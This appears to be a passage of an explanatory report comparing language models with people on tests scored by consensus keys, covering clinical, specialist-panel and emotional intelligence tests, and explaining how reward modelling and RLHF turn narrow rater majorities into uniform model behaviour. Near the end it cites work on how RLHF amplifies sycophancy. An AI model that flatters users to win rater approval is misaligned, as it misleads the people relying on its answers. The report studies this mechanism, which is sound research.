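Some of the clearest low results come from script concordance tests. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* describes 750 questions from ten medical exam datasets, covering different countries and specialties, and compares four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, who have completed their training. GPT-4o did best with 63.6%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 58.8%, o1-preview with 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 54.4%. The models matched or beat students on several of the exams, but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

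McCoy and colleagues published the full study, which tested ten models, in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMED Project's summary of the paper, OpenAI's o3 overtook GPT-4o by scoring 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The best model still scored below senior residents and attending physicians.

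The models lost points by giving extreme answers. They often rated a new fact as strongly supporting or strongly contradicting a diagnosis, and often failed to recognise when a fact should change nothing. This was especially common in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. But o3 is also a reasoning model, so this training does not always lead to a low score.

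Extreme answers can lower a score sharply, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 specialists judge a new finding, and 12 of them choose 0 (no change), seven choose +1 and one chooses +2. Under the script concordance rule, these answers earn 1, 0.58 and 0.08 points. A doctor who answers like a randomly chosen panel member averages 0.81. On many questions like this, a model that gives the panel's most common answer two thirds of the time and +2 the rest of the time averages 0.69. The model scores lower even though it gives the most common answer more often than the doctor, who does so 60% of the time, because its errors are much larger.

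Models can also pass on this tendency if they set the answer key. Hudon (2025), in *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, used a panel of three AI systems, each with and without course materials, to score 25 second-year medical students. ChatGPT had also written the questions. The students averaged 22.8 out of 32. Those who scored lower were more likely to answer that a new fact had no effect on the diagnosis or only slightly supported it.

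If the systems on the panel leaned towards extreme answers, students would have lost marks for appropriate caution. The students might equally have been too cautious. There is no way to tell which is true, because no panel of doctors answered the questions.

### Matching the votes of specialist panels

Two studies from September 2026 compared models with panels that vote on medical practice. In the first, a panel of 77 spine surgeons had voted on what studies of endoscopic disc surgery, which is done through a small opening with a camera, should report. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how strongly they agreed that studies should report each of 166 items.

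The models ranked the items in roughly the same order as the surgeons. The correlation with the surgeons' ranking was 0.57 for GPT-5.2, 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71 for Gemini 3 Pro. But when the researchers sorted the panel's votes and the models' answers into three levels of support, each model matched the panel on only 51% or 52% of the items. The panel had strongly supported 82 of the 166 items, so a model that strongly supported every item would have matched the panel on 49%.

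The three models agreed or strongly agreed with between 81% and 96% of the items. All three supported 31 items that fewer than half of the surgeons had endorsed, such as a device's speed settings. Only one item had the support of at least 85% of the surgeons but not of all three models.

Agreement is low partly because the panel's percentage measures how many surgeons supported an item, while a model's answer expresses how strongly it supports the item. A model could think an item mildly useful and still know that surgeons disagree about it, and the researchers did not ask the models to predict the vote. The prompt's wording also affected the answers. In a subset of 40 items, GPT-5.2 agreed or strongly agreed 95% of the time when it answered in words, but 65% of the time when a second prompt required a single digit and ruled out declining.

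The second panel was 70 breast cancer specialists who voted at a 2025 conference on treatments where the evidence is unclear. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 81 of the conference's multiple-choice questions. Individual models chose the panel's most popular answer 54% to 64% of the time, and the overall rate was 59%, compared with about 30% for random guessing. On questions with at least three options, the models chose one of the panel's two most popular answers 77% to 89% of the time.

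The models' agreement with the specialists depended mainly on how united the specialists were. It stayed below 50% where the panel was badly divided and reached 75% to 100% where the panel was nearly unanimous. This pattern would appear if the models had learned the prevailing view, but also if the evidence was clearer on the questions where the specialists agreed.

An oncologist on the research team reviewed the 40 questions on which at most two of the four models had matched the panel. He attributed 18 of the disagreements to missing knowledge or faulty reasoning by the models. He considered their answers defensible alternatives in 14 cases, and in the other eight he thought they had made a useful point that fitted the evidence. These are one person's judgements, and he knew both the panel's and the models' answers. Still, they suggest that when a model disagrees with an expert panel, it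 is often but not always wrong.

Neither study scored individual specialists, so neither shows whether the models agreed with the panel more or less often than a typical member did. For the breast cancer questions, the right comparison would be the average share of the vote that went to the most popular answer. If that share were 59%, the average specialist would have chosen the most popular answer as often as the models did.

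### Bias and spread in these results

The published figures on American social norms allow a rough check of the earlier rule that a model outscores the average person when its bias is smaller than the spread of people's answers. About 40 people rated each scenario, and the average rating typically had a standard error of 0.32, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2.0 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person's rating is about 1.6 points from the mean, more than twice GPT-4.5's error of 0.68. Because people's ratings vary so widely, GPT-4.5 could be badly wrong about reading in church and still outscore everyone.

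A model has less room for error with experienced doctors, because their training and experience make their judgements more alike. The models in the script concordance study were also consistently biased towards extreme answers, and such a bias does not cancel out over 750 questions. On the common sense statements, many people sided with the majority and predicted it well. Mixtral's score of 82.3% was the highest of any model, but more than a third of participants did at least as well on their own 50 statements.

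The spread of people's answers also depends on who takes the test. Senior residents outscored the models on script concordance questions, while students often did not. The pilot applicants probably varied less than the general public would, because they were similar in age and education and were all applying for the same kind of place.

### Have newer models done better?

More capable models do not always match the consensus better. GPT-5 had a larger mean error than GPT-4.5 on American norms, although its estimates correlated slightly better with people's ratings. On the norms of 90 societies, GPT-5.4 had a mean error of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for GPT-5. In the script concordance study, the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro had in the preprint, while o3 scored clearly higher than o1-preview.

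Nguyen and colleagues found that within families of models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a score about 8.6 percentage points higher. But across 24 models, they found no significant correlation between common sense scores and ratings on LMArena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. GPT-4o was among the models people liked, yet it scored lower than two thirds of the participants.

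One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct solutions and responses that people prefer, rather than answers that match a particular group's average. This training can make a model more useful while moving its typical answer away from the group's. The script concordance results fit this explanation, since several models trained for step-by-step reasoning did worse than GPT-4o.

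Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the scores don't show the limits of what current systems can do. This applies most to the situational judgment and MSCEIT results from 2024. The studies of 90 societies and of the surgeons' panel used models from late 2025 and early 2026, and the models in both still had large biases.

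## Is the answer key the reason for the high scores?

Typical answers earn high marks on tests with consensus keys, and some language models have earned high marks on such tests. The first fact may explain the second, but there are at least three other possible explanations. The models may know the subject, they may have met the questions or answers in their training data, or the people in the comparison may have had an unusually low average. These explanations lead to different predictions:

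- If the consensus key is responsible, models should lead people by more on tests with consensus keys than on other tests. On questions that the majority gets wrong, they should give the majority's wrong answer.
- If the models know the subject, they should lead under any sound key, even on questions that most people get wrong.
- If the training data is responsible, models should do best on published tests, and their scores should fall when someone rewords the questions.
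- If the human comparison is too weak, the lead should shrink when other people take the same test with the same instructions and scoring.

Several of these could be true at once.

### Five tests with different keys

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, compared models with people on five tests whose keys have different origins. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave each test ten times to each of six models: DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Copilot 365, ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1. The models averaged 81%, while people in the original validation studies averaged 56%.

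One of the five, the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), has an expert consensus key. It contains the question about Connie and her former colleague Wai-Hin. The other four have theory keys:

- The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU) uses Roseman's theory of how appraisals produce emotions.
- In GEMOK-Blends, test takers read about a person's situation, thoughts and bodily reactions, and choose the pair of emotions that fits best. The key comes from patterns that theory and research associate with each emotion.
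- In the Regulation part of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), test takers imagine an upsetting event at work and pick two of four thoughts. They earn half a point for each thought that the theory counts as helpful, such as accepting the situation, and nothing for thoughts such as blaming others.
- In the Management part of the GECo, a colleague or client is emotional, and test takers choose between avoiding, accommodating, competing, compromising and collaborating. A theory of conflict determines which response suits the situation, and each of the five is correct in four of the 20 questions.

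The table shows the average scores. The last column comes from the second half of the study, for which Schlegel and colleagues recruited between 90 and 97 new people for each test. These people took shortened versions of the STEM and the STEU.

| Test | Type of key | Random guessing | Models | People, original studies | People, new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Expert consensus | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
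| STEU | Theory | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GEMOK-Blends | Theory | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GECo Regulation | Theory | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| GECo Management | Theory | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Models beat people on all four tests with theory keys, so a consensus key can't be the whole explanation for their high scores. In the original comparison, the models led by 0.26 on the STEM, which has a consensus key, but by 0.30 on each part of the GECo. They led by 0.18 on both the STEU and GEMOK-Blends.

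Even an answer key based on theory is not independent. Austin (2010), in *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence*, points out that the STEU's answers are correct only within Roseman's theory and that nobody can verify them objectively. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities in Conflict Management* reports that the makers of GECo Management combined the theory of conflict with validation by experts. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study by Dalal and colleagues in which people judged some of a model's "wrong" answers on the STEU to be reasonable.

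Typical answers can also score well when the answer key comes from a theory. For example, Roseman's theory implies that an employee will feel relief when an unpleasant supervisor leaves, and most people would probably say the same. On questions like this, a model that always gives the most popular answer will outscore the average person.

Results for individual questions offer a rough check on whether the models were giving the most popular human answer. Across 105 questions, the share of people who answered correctly correlated at 0.46 with the share of correct answers from the models. Suppose the models always gave the most popular human answer, the share of people who were right ranged evenly from 25% to 100%, and the correct answer was the most popular one whenever more than 40% of people chose it. People would then average about 0.63 and the models 0.80, close to the real scores, but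 the correlation would be about 0.69 instead of 0.46.

The lower figure suggests that the models did more than repeat the most popular answer, but the evidence is weak. Chance variation in the human scores would also lower the correlation, and so would a model's mistakes about which answer is popular.

### Does the larger lead on the STEM mean anything?

The models' original lead was larger on the STEM than on the STEU, which seems to fit the idea that consensus keys favour them, although people's and models' STEM scores may not be on the same scale. In the two tests' shared validation study, the 112 Australian students who took the STEM were among the 200 who took the STEU.

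Carolyn MacCann, who developed both tests with Richard Roberts, explains the STEM's scoring in the slides *What are the Optimum Test Development Decisions for Making Situational Judgment Tests*. She reports that twelve experts picked the best response to each question, that she excluded one of the experts, and that an answer earned the proportion of experts who had chosen it. Under this method, called proportion scoring, even the best answer usually earns less than a full point. Schlegel and colleagues instead gave the models 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

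Suppose, for illustration, that on every question eight of the 11 remaining experts choose the best response, two choose another and one chooses a third. A person who picks the best response 69% of the time, and otherwise picks at random from the rest, scores 0.69 with right-or-wrong scoring but about 0.53 with proportion scoring, where the highest possible score is 0.73. The original students averaged 0.52, so they may have done about as well as the new sample, which averaged 0.69.

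Other studies that scored the STEM as right or wrong also found higher averages. People who took a 20-question German version got 63% right, according to *Self-Reported Levels of Personality Functioning from the Operationalized Psychodynamic Diagnosis (OPD) System*. The models' lead over the new sample on the STEM is only 0.09, the smallest of the five. With a lead that small, roughly a quarter of people would outscore the average model. This estimate assumes that the 18 questions in the short version are about as hard as the full 44.

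The human average on the STEU also depends on who takes it. Austin gave the full test to 331 students in the UK, who averaged 28.5 out of 42, or 0.68. Against that average, the models' lead falls from 0.18 to 0.10. A weak comparison group therefore explains only part of the lead, because each of the six models still scored above the new samples' averages on all five tests.

The statistical tests in the study make the differences look more certain than they are. Schlegel and colleagues counted ten runs of each of six models as 60 separate respondents. But runs of the same model were nearly identical, and DeepSeek V3 got the same score on GEMOK-Blends all ten times. Repeating the runs shows how consistent a model is but adds almost nothing to what is known about models in general. Even six would overstate the number of independent respondents, because the models tended to succeed and fail on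 the same questions, with an agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Were people and models doing the same task?

On the STEM, people choose the most effective action, which tests their knowledge. On the GECo, they choose what they themselves would think or do. Schlegel and colleagues report that the models received the original instructions, which they summarise as an instruction "to choose the correct response option". If the models looked for the correct answers on the GECo, they were doing a different task from the people.

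MacCann's slides review research on this difference in tests of social judgement. Scores are more closely related to personality when people say what they would do, and more closely related to intelligence when they say what would be most effective.

On GECo Regulation, picking two thoughts at random earns 0.50 on average, and people scored only 0.54 to 0.56. This is more likely because many of them honestly reported that they would blame their boss or dwell on the problem than because they don't know which thoughts are helpful. Models have no such habits to report, so their lead on this test, which is their largest, is poor evidence that they know more about emotions than people do.

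GECo Management has the same weakness, but the models' score there is harder to explain by a general preference for agreeable answers. Always choosing to collaborate would score 0.20, the same as guessing. To reach 0.75, the models had to choose competing or avoiding when the theory favours them.

### Had the models seen the tests?

Austin notes that MacCann and Roberts made the STEM, the STEU and their answer keys freely available to researchers. GEMOK-Blends is also available online, but the questions in GECo Regulation are under copyright, and Schlegel and colleagues could print only summaries of most of them. If the models scored high because they had already seen the tests, they should have done worse on GECo Regulation than on the published tests.

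Tests with different numbers of options can be compared by dividing the models' gain over guessing by the largest possible gain. The models achieved 72% of the possible gain on GECo Regulation, 71% on the STEM, 73% on the STEU and 81% on GEMOK-Blends. These results are evidence against exposure to the tests in training as the main cause of the high scores, though copyright doesn't guarantee that a test stayed out of the training data. Some chatbots also scored higher than the pilot applicants on the German teamwork test, whose key was unpublished.

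Exposure to test questions is common enough in general to be worth checking directly. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, by searching for the questions on the web, rewording them to see whether accuracy fell, and testing whether models could reconstruct them. The web search identified 13.8% of the questions as contaminated, and 72.5% of them showed signs of memorisation in tests of six leading models. Researchers could apply the same three methods to emotional intelligence tests.

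### Questions written by a model

Schlegel and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-4 to write new questions and answer keys for all five tests. The model had just taken each test, and the researchers had told it the correct answers to the questions it got wrong. It wrote 105 new questions, and the researchers had 434 people compare them with the originals to check whether they were just paraphrases. The raters saw no close match for 88% of the new questions.

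The 467 people in the new samples then took both the original and the model's version of a test. The two versions were about equally hard overall, with averages of 0.62 and 0.63, and people who did well on one tended to do well on the other. The average correlation was 0.46, which understates the relationship because the tests are short and imprecise. On GECo Management, for example, the internal consistency of the two versions limits the correlation to about 0.46, and the actual correlation was 0.42.

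Memorising the original answers wouldn't have been enough to write a workable test, so the result weakens the case that exposure to those answers explains the high scores. It is weaker evidence on whether the model understands emotions or predicts what people say about them. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, a summary of the study for general readers, argues that solving and writing such tests reflects "a high level of conceptual understanding". But a model that had learned which reactions people usually consider sensible could also write a workable test, and nobody checked its answers against an independent key.

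On the version of the STEM that ChatGPT-4 wrote, people chose the answer in the model's key 93% of the time, compared with 69% on the original. The model had written questions whose answers seemed obvious to nearly everyone. On its version of GEMOK-Blends, people agreed with the key only 47% of the time, compared with 68% on the original, and on several questions hardly anyone chose the keyed answer. Those questions may be difficult, or the model's key may be wrong.

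### Uniform answers are not always typical answers

Consistent answers raise a model's score under a consensus key only if they match most people's answers, and research on the variety of models' answers shows that models' consistent answers often don't.

In an early example, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) put the questions from 14 psychology studies to GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times each, at a temperature of 1 (*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*). In six of the studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, even though people disagreed. For example, GPT-3.5 chose a kiss from a favourite movie star over $50 in every run, while a large international sample of people split 51% to 49%.

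When GPT-3.5 gave the same answer in every run, that answer was often unpopular with people. For example, every run chose to travel to a distant store for a discount on an expensive item, which only 32% of people would do. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions uniformly, and the published human percentages are complete for eight of them. On those eight, it gave the most common human answer four times, while the average person would have given it about 4.5 times. With mode scoring, the model would have scored slightly below average despite its consistency.

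Some of the model's answers also depended on the order of the options. It identified as strongly conservative in more than 99% of runs when that option came last, and as strongly liberal in more than 99% when the researchers reversed the list. Reversing the options did not change six of the nine uniform answers.

The pattern persists in newer systems. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 short requests, such as to name a tree, and each model answered each request up to eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. Even when the request was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

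For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students who had listed examples in an earlier study. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers but 36% of the students' first answers. The two groups often favoured different words. Two thirds of the students named the United States as a country, while the models named it twice in 820 answers.

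Parikh also counted each model once, by its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full data on the students. Models and students had the same top answer in only five. These questions have no best answer, but if a consensus key gave a point for the students' top answer, someone who always gave the models' top answer would score 5 out of 14, or 36%. The students would average 34%. Being uniform would give the models almost no advantage, because their top answer so often differs from the students'.

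### Where the uniformity comes from

A reward model could make answers more uniform by giving typical text higher scores. Parikh cites several studies that link training on human preferences to a loss of variety, but his own measurements suggest that much of the loss happens before that training.

He tested versions of open models saved after each stage of training. After basic text prediction comes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example answers, and then preference training. In the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3.1, the share of answers matching the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% with fine-tuning. It was 58% after preference training and 57% after a last stage of reinforcement learning. In Tülu 3, it rose from 5% to 22% with fine-tuning, then fell to 19% and 18% after the two later stages.

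Part of the first jump comes from the model learning to answer questions at all, because a model trained only to predict text tends to continue the text instead. The preferences partly exist before fine-tuning. When Parikh had the untuned models rank a few of the most popular answers, they put the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning seems to make models give their favourite answer more consistently, and preference training then changes the spread only a little. The stages may work differently in the largest commercial models, whose developers don't release the intermediate versions.

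Step-by-step reasoning also makes answers more uniform. Of 25 models that let users switch it off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

### Models also do well when facts set the key

Models may do well on emotional intelligence tests, whatever the answer key, because they know a great deal about many subjects. Their results on tests with independent keys make this plausible. In *Potential of large language models for rapid clinical information support*, a range of models averaged 90% on a 15-question test of knowledge about acute kidney injury. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and o3-mini at its highest setting answered every question correctly. The weakest models scored 73%, which only 16% of the human participants matched or beat. The best person scored 87%. Stronger models have since replaced the models tested.

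General ability doesn't explain all the scores either, since strong models have trailed experienced doctors on script concordance tests. Those tests use expert consensus keys, so such a key doesn't guarantee a high score.

Models can outscore people on tests that have no consensus key, and they can score lower than people on tests that do. Knowledge and weak human comparisons both probably contribute to the high scores on emotional intelligence tests, and exposure looks less important. How much the key adds is still unknown, because the tests being compared differ in much more than their keys.

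### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would score the same answers with two keys, one set by consensus and one by an independent source, such as what a person in a recorded conversation later said they had felt. Researchers would write new questions and keep them unpublished. They would build the consensus key from a separate group of people so that no test-taker's own answers helped set it. The most popular answer would need to be wrong on some of the questions.

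Suppose a test has 100 questions and the most popular answer is right on 70 of them. On every question, 60% of people choose the most popular answer. On the 30 misleading questions, where the most popular answer is wrong, 25% choose the right one. The table compares the average person with two imaginary models. One always gives the most popular answer. The other is right 90% of the time on both kinds of question, and gives the most popular answer when it gets a misleading question wrong.

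| Respondent | Consensus key | Independent key | Independent key, misleading questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60 | 49.5 | 7.5 |
| Model that gives the most popular answer | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Model that is right 90% of the time | 66 | 90 | 27 |

Both models beat the average person under both keys, so a win under either key alone doesn't distinguish them. But when the independent key replaces the consensus key, the first model's lead over people falls from 40 points to about 20, while the second model's rises from 6 to about 40. The misleading questions separate the models even more clearly. A real model would probably fall somewhere in between, and the change in its lead would show how much it gains from the consensus key.

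People and models would need identical instructions and answer formats. Researchers could ask half of each group for the correct answer and the other half for the answer most people would choose. This would show whether respondents who give a popular wrong answer believe it or are only predicting what others would say. Researchers should also count each model once, however often they run it, and test models from many developers.

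MacCann (2006) did something similar with people in *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*. She scored ordinary intelligence tests both by their usual keys and by consensus, to find out whether the scoring method made emotional intelligence look like a separate ability. She also made a second key for the STEM, based on research into how people cope with stress. Researchers could start by giving the STEM to people and current models and scoring every answer with both keys. Neither key is independent, but a large change in the models' lead would be the first direct sign that the choice of key matters.

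## What does a reward model learn when people disagree?

Developers use people's agreement to train language models, much as test makers use it to set a consensus key. A reward model learns from raters' choices between answers, and its scores then guide the language model's training. This process can turn a narrow majority among raters into nearly uniform behaviour in the language model.

### From votes to rewards

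Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

P depends only on the gap between the rewards, because adding the same amount to both leaves P unchanged. If the rewards are equal, P is 50%.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share p of raters prefers A, the average error is −p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P). It is smallest when P equals p, which requires

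r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the vote. A 60–40 split gives a gap of 0.405 (ln 1.5), a 90–10 split gives 2.20, and an even split gives 0. In practice, a reward model is trained on few votes for any one pair and has to generalise from similar pairs, so its gaps only approximate these values.

The reward gap therefore reflects how large the majority was. Developers lose that information if they replace the raters' choices with a single majority label. Every pair then looks unanimous, and the gap keeps growing until something else in training limits it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models trained in these two ways, along with newer kinds, on four datasets in which raters disagreed.

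### How training enlarges a majority

If a language model simply maximised its average reward, it would always give the answer with the highest reward, however small the lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) illustrates this with a vote of 51% to 49%, after which the model would ignore the minority completely. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training.) Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximises

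average reward − b × (distance from the starting model),

where b is the strength of the penalty and the distance is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / b) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two answers, this multiplies the odds of A by exp(gap / b).

Suppose the starting model chooses A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. At b = 1, training multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, so the trained model chooses A 60% of the time. At b = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(4.05), or about 58, so the model chooses A about 98% of the time. The table gives the results for other votes and penalties.

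| Raters who prefer A | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves the general result for two answers. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on preference data without a separate reward model. When the starting odds are even, b works just like a temperature setting applied to the vote. The rewards preserve the size of the majority, as proportion scoring does, but a weak penalty has the same effect as mode scoring.

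The result also depends on the starting model. If that model chooses A 60% of the time, training at b = 1 raises this to 69%, because the vote adds to the model's existing tendency to choose A. If it chooses A only 10% of the time, training raises this to 14% at b = 1 and about 86% at b = 0.1.

Developers can also generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that this, like penalised training, shifts probability towards answers with high rewards. If a model is equally likely to answer A or B, and A has the higher reward, developers who generate four answers will keep A unless all four are B, so they keep A 94% of the time. The figure is the same whether 51% or 99% of raters preferred A, because the selection depends only on which reward is higher.

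These calculations describe the best possible solution, which real training may not reach. The evidence on how much preference training narrows models' answers is mixed. Parikh measured two families of open models and found that most of the loss of variety came earlier, when developers trained the models on example answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage with the largest loss differs between model families, and that some models give more varied answers than the data they should match.

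Whatever the cause, the narrowing can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions gave the same option more than 94% of the time when asked to choose uniformly at random. In some cases the most likely option was over a million times as probable as another, a gap too large for any available temperature setting to even out.

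### Counting people instead of benefits

A vote records which answer people prefer but not how much the choice matters to them. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 40% gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. The average benefit is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. If everyone votes for the answer that helps them, A still wins and gets the higher reward. A model that gives the two answers equally often provides an average benefit of 2.3. After training at b = 0.1, it nearly always gives A, and the average benefit falls to about 0.66.

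*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more realistic hypothetical case. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students miss information they need to afford college.

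The researchers call anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model, such as a rater's income, "hidden context". They prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count, which is named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

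With two answers, the Borda count gives the same winner as a majority vote, but with three it may not. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to both alternatives. If the data had contained only A and B, A would have received the higher reward. Including a third answer that nobody ranks first can therefore change which of the other two the language model learns to give.

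The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely placed B last, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the rewards rank answers by mean benefit when people's departures from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, as ordinary random error might. But they also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone. In the two-answer example, if the 60% gained 10 units from A and the 40% gained 1 unit from B, every vote would stay the same, but A would now have the higher mean benefit.

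### Do raters prefer typical text?

Raters may also favour an answer because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it with psychological research showing that people tend to like familiar text and find it more truthful. They measured how typical an answer was by the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, assigned to it.

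Their main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings of each answer's correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair sharing a prompt and a correctness rating, and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival, depending on the base model.

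In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one about 54% to 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a human bias, because the comparison did not control for correctness and GPT-4, rather than people, labelled one of the datasets. Even in the matched HelpSteer pairs, the more typical answers may have been more helpful because they were clearer or better organised.

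Zhang and colleagues model the reward as an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. If several answers are equally good, penalised training raises each answer's starting probability to the power 1 + α/b and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where b is the weight of the penalty.

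For the photographed face from earlier, the starting model gives "sad" a probability of 60%, "scared" 20%, "angry" 15% and "happy" 5%. If raters consider the labels equally good apart from their typicality, training with α = 0.57 raises the probability of "sad" to about 76% at b = 1 and 99.9% at b = 0.1. The example is only illustrative, because the researchers estimated α from the average probability per token, which makes α hard to apply to answers of different lengths.

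Typicality bias would lead a model towards what people commonly write, even when raters see no difference in correctness. That would help the model on a test scored by general consensus if the people who set the key gave answers similar to those in the training text.

Models can still give the less typical answers after training. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response, the models' creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

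### How high can a reward model score?

Some tests of reward models count a model's judgment as correct if it matches people's. *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used benchmark, contains prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. A reward model passes an item by scoring the chosen answer higher.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, the website now called LMArena. The researchers argue that pooling many people's votes avoids fitting any one person's taste. They also included questions whose right answers don't depend on votes, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks.

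Each comparison on such a website has only one voter, who may disagree with most people. If 60% of people prefer A, a reward model that predicts the majority will match a randomly chosen voter only 60% of the time. The highest possible accuracy is therefore the majority's average share of the vote across all pairs.

Agreement between raters gives a rough range for this ceiling. If two raters agree on a share g of the pairs, the best possible accuracy at predicting a single rater lies between

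g and (1 + √(2g − 1)) / 2.

The ceiling is lowest when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and highest when they split in the same proportion on every pair.

In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, three annotators with doctorates agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their rankings. If the first figure means agreement on pairs, the ceiling on accuracy in predicting one annotator would be between 63% and 75%. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports agreement of around 80% in a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs, which puts the corresponding ceiling between 80% and 89%.

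An answer key based on more raters is easier to predict. When people split 60–40 between two answers, someone who knows which answer most people prefer will match one rater 60% of the time, the majority of three raters about 65% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 85%.

*DualEval* (2026) reports how often two reward models picked the response that human voters preferred, excluding ties. A proprietary model did so 72% to 88% of the time, depending on the subject, and a public model 57% to 71%. Both did best on mathematics, where a correct answer gives voters a clear reason to agree. Most of these pairs presumably had only one voter, so we can't tell how often voters would have agreed with each other, and a score of 74% could be close to the highest possible or well below it.

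### Benchmarks that check correctness

Other benchmarks avoid the problem by testing for correct answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) does this partly because preference labels are subjective. On most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. The best reward model tested averaged 84.1% overall but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

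One part of the benchmark covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and keeps the correct answers' scores close together. This scoring penalises arbitrary preferences among correct answers, which later training could amplify.

Agreement still helped set the answer key. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate, and the researchers checked only some of the results. For mathematics, they used majority voting to find candidate answers and then checked every item by hand.

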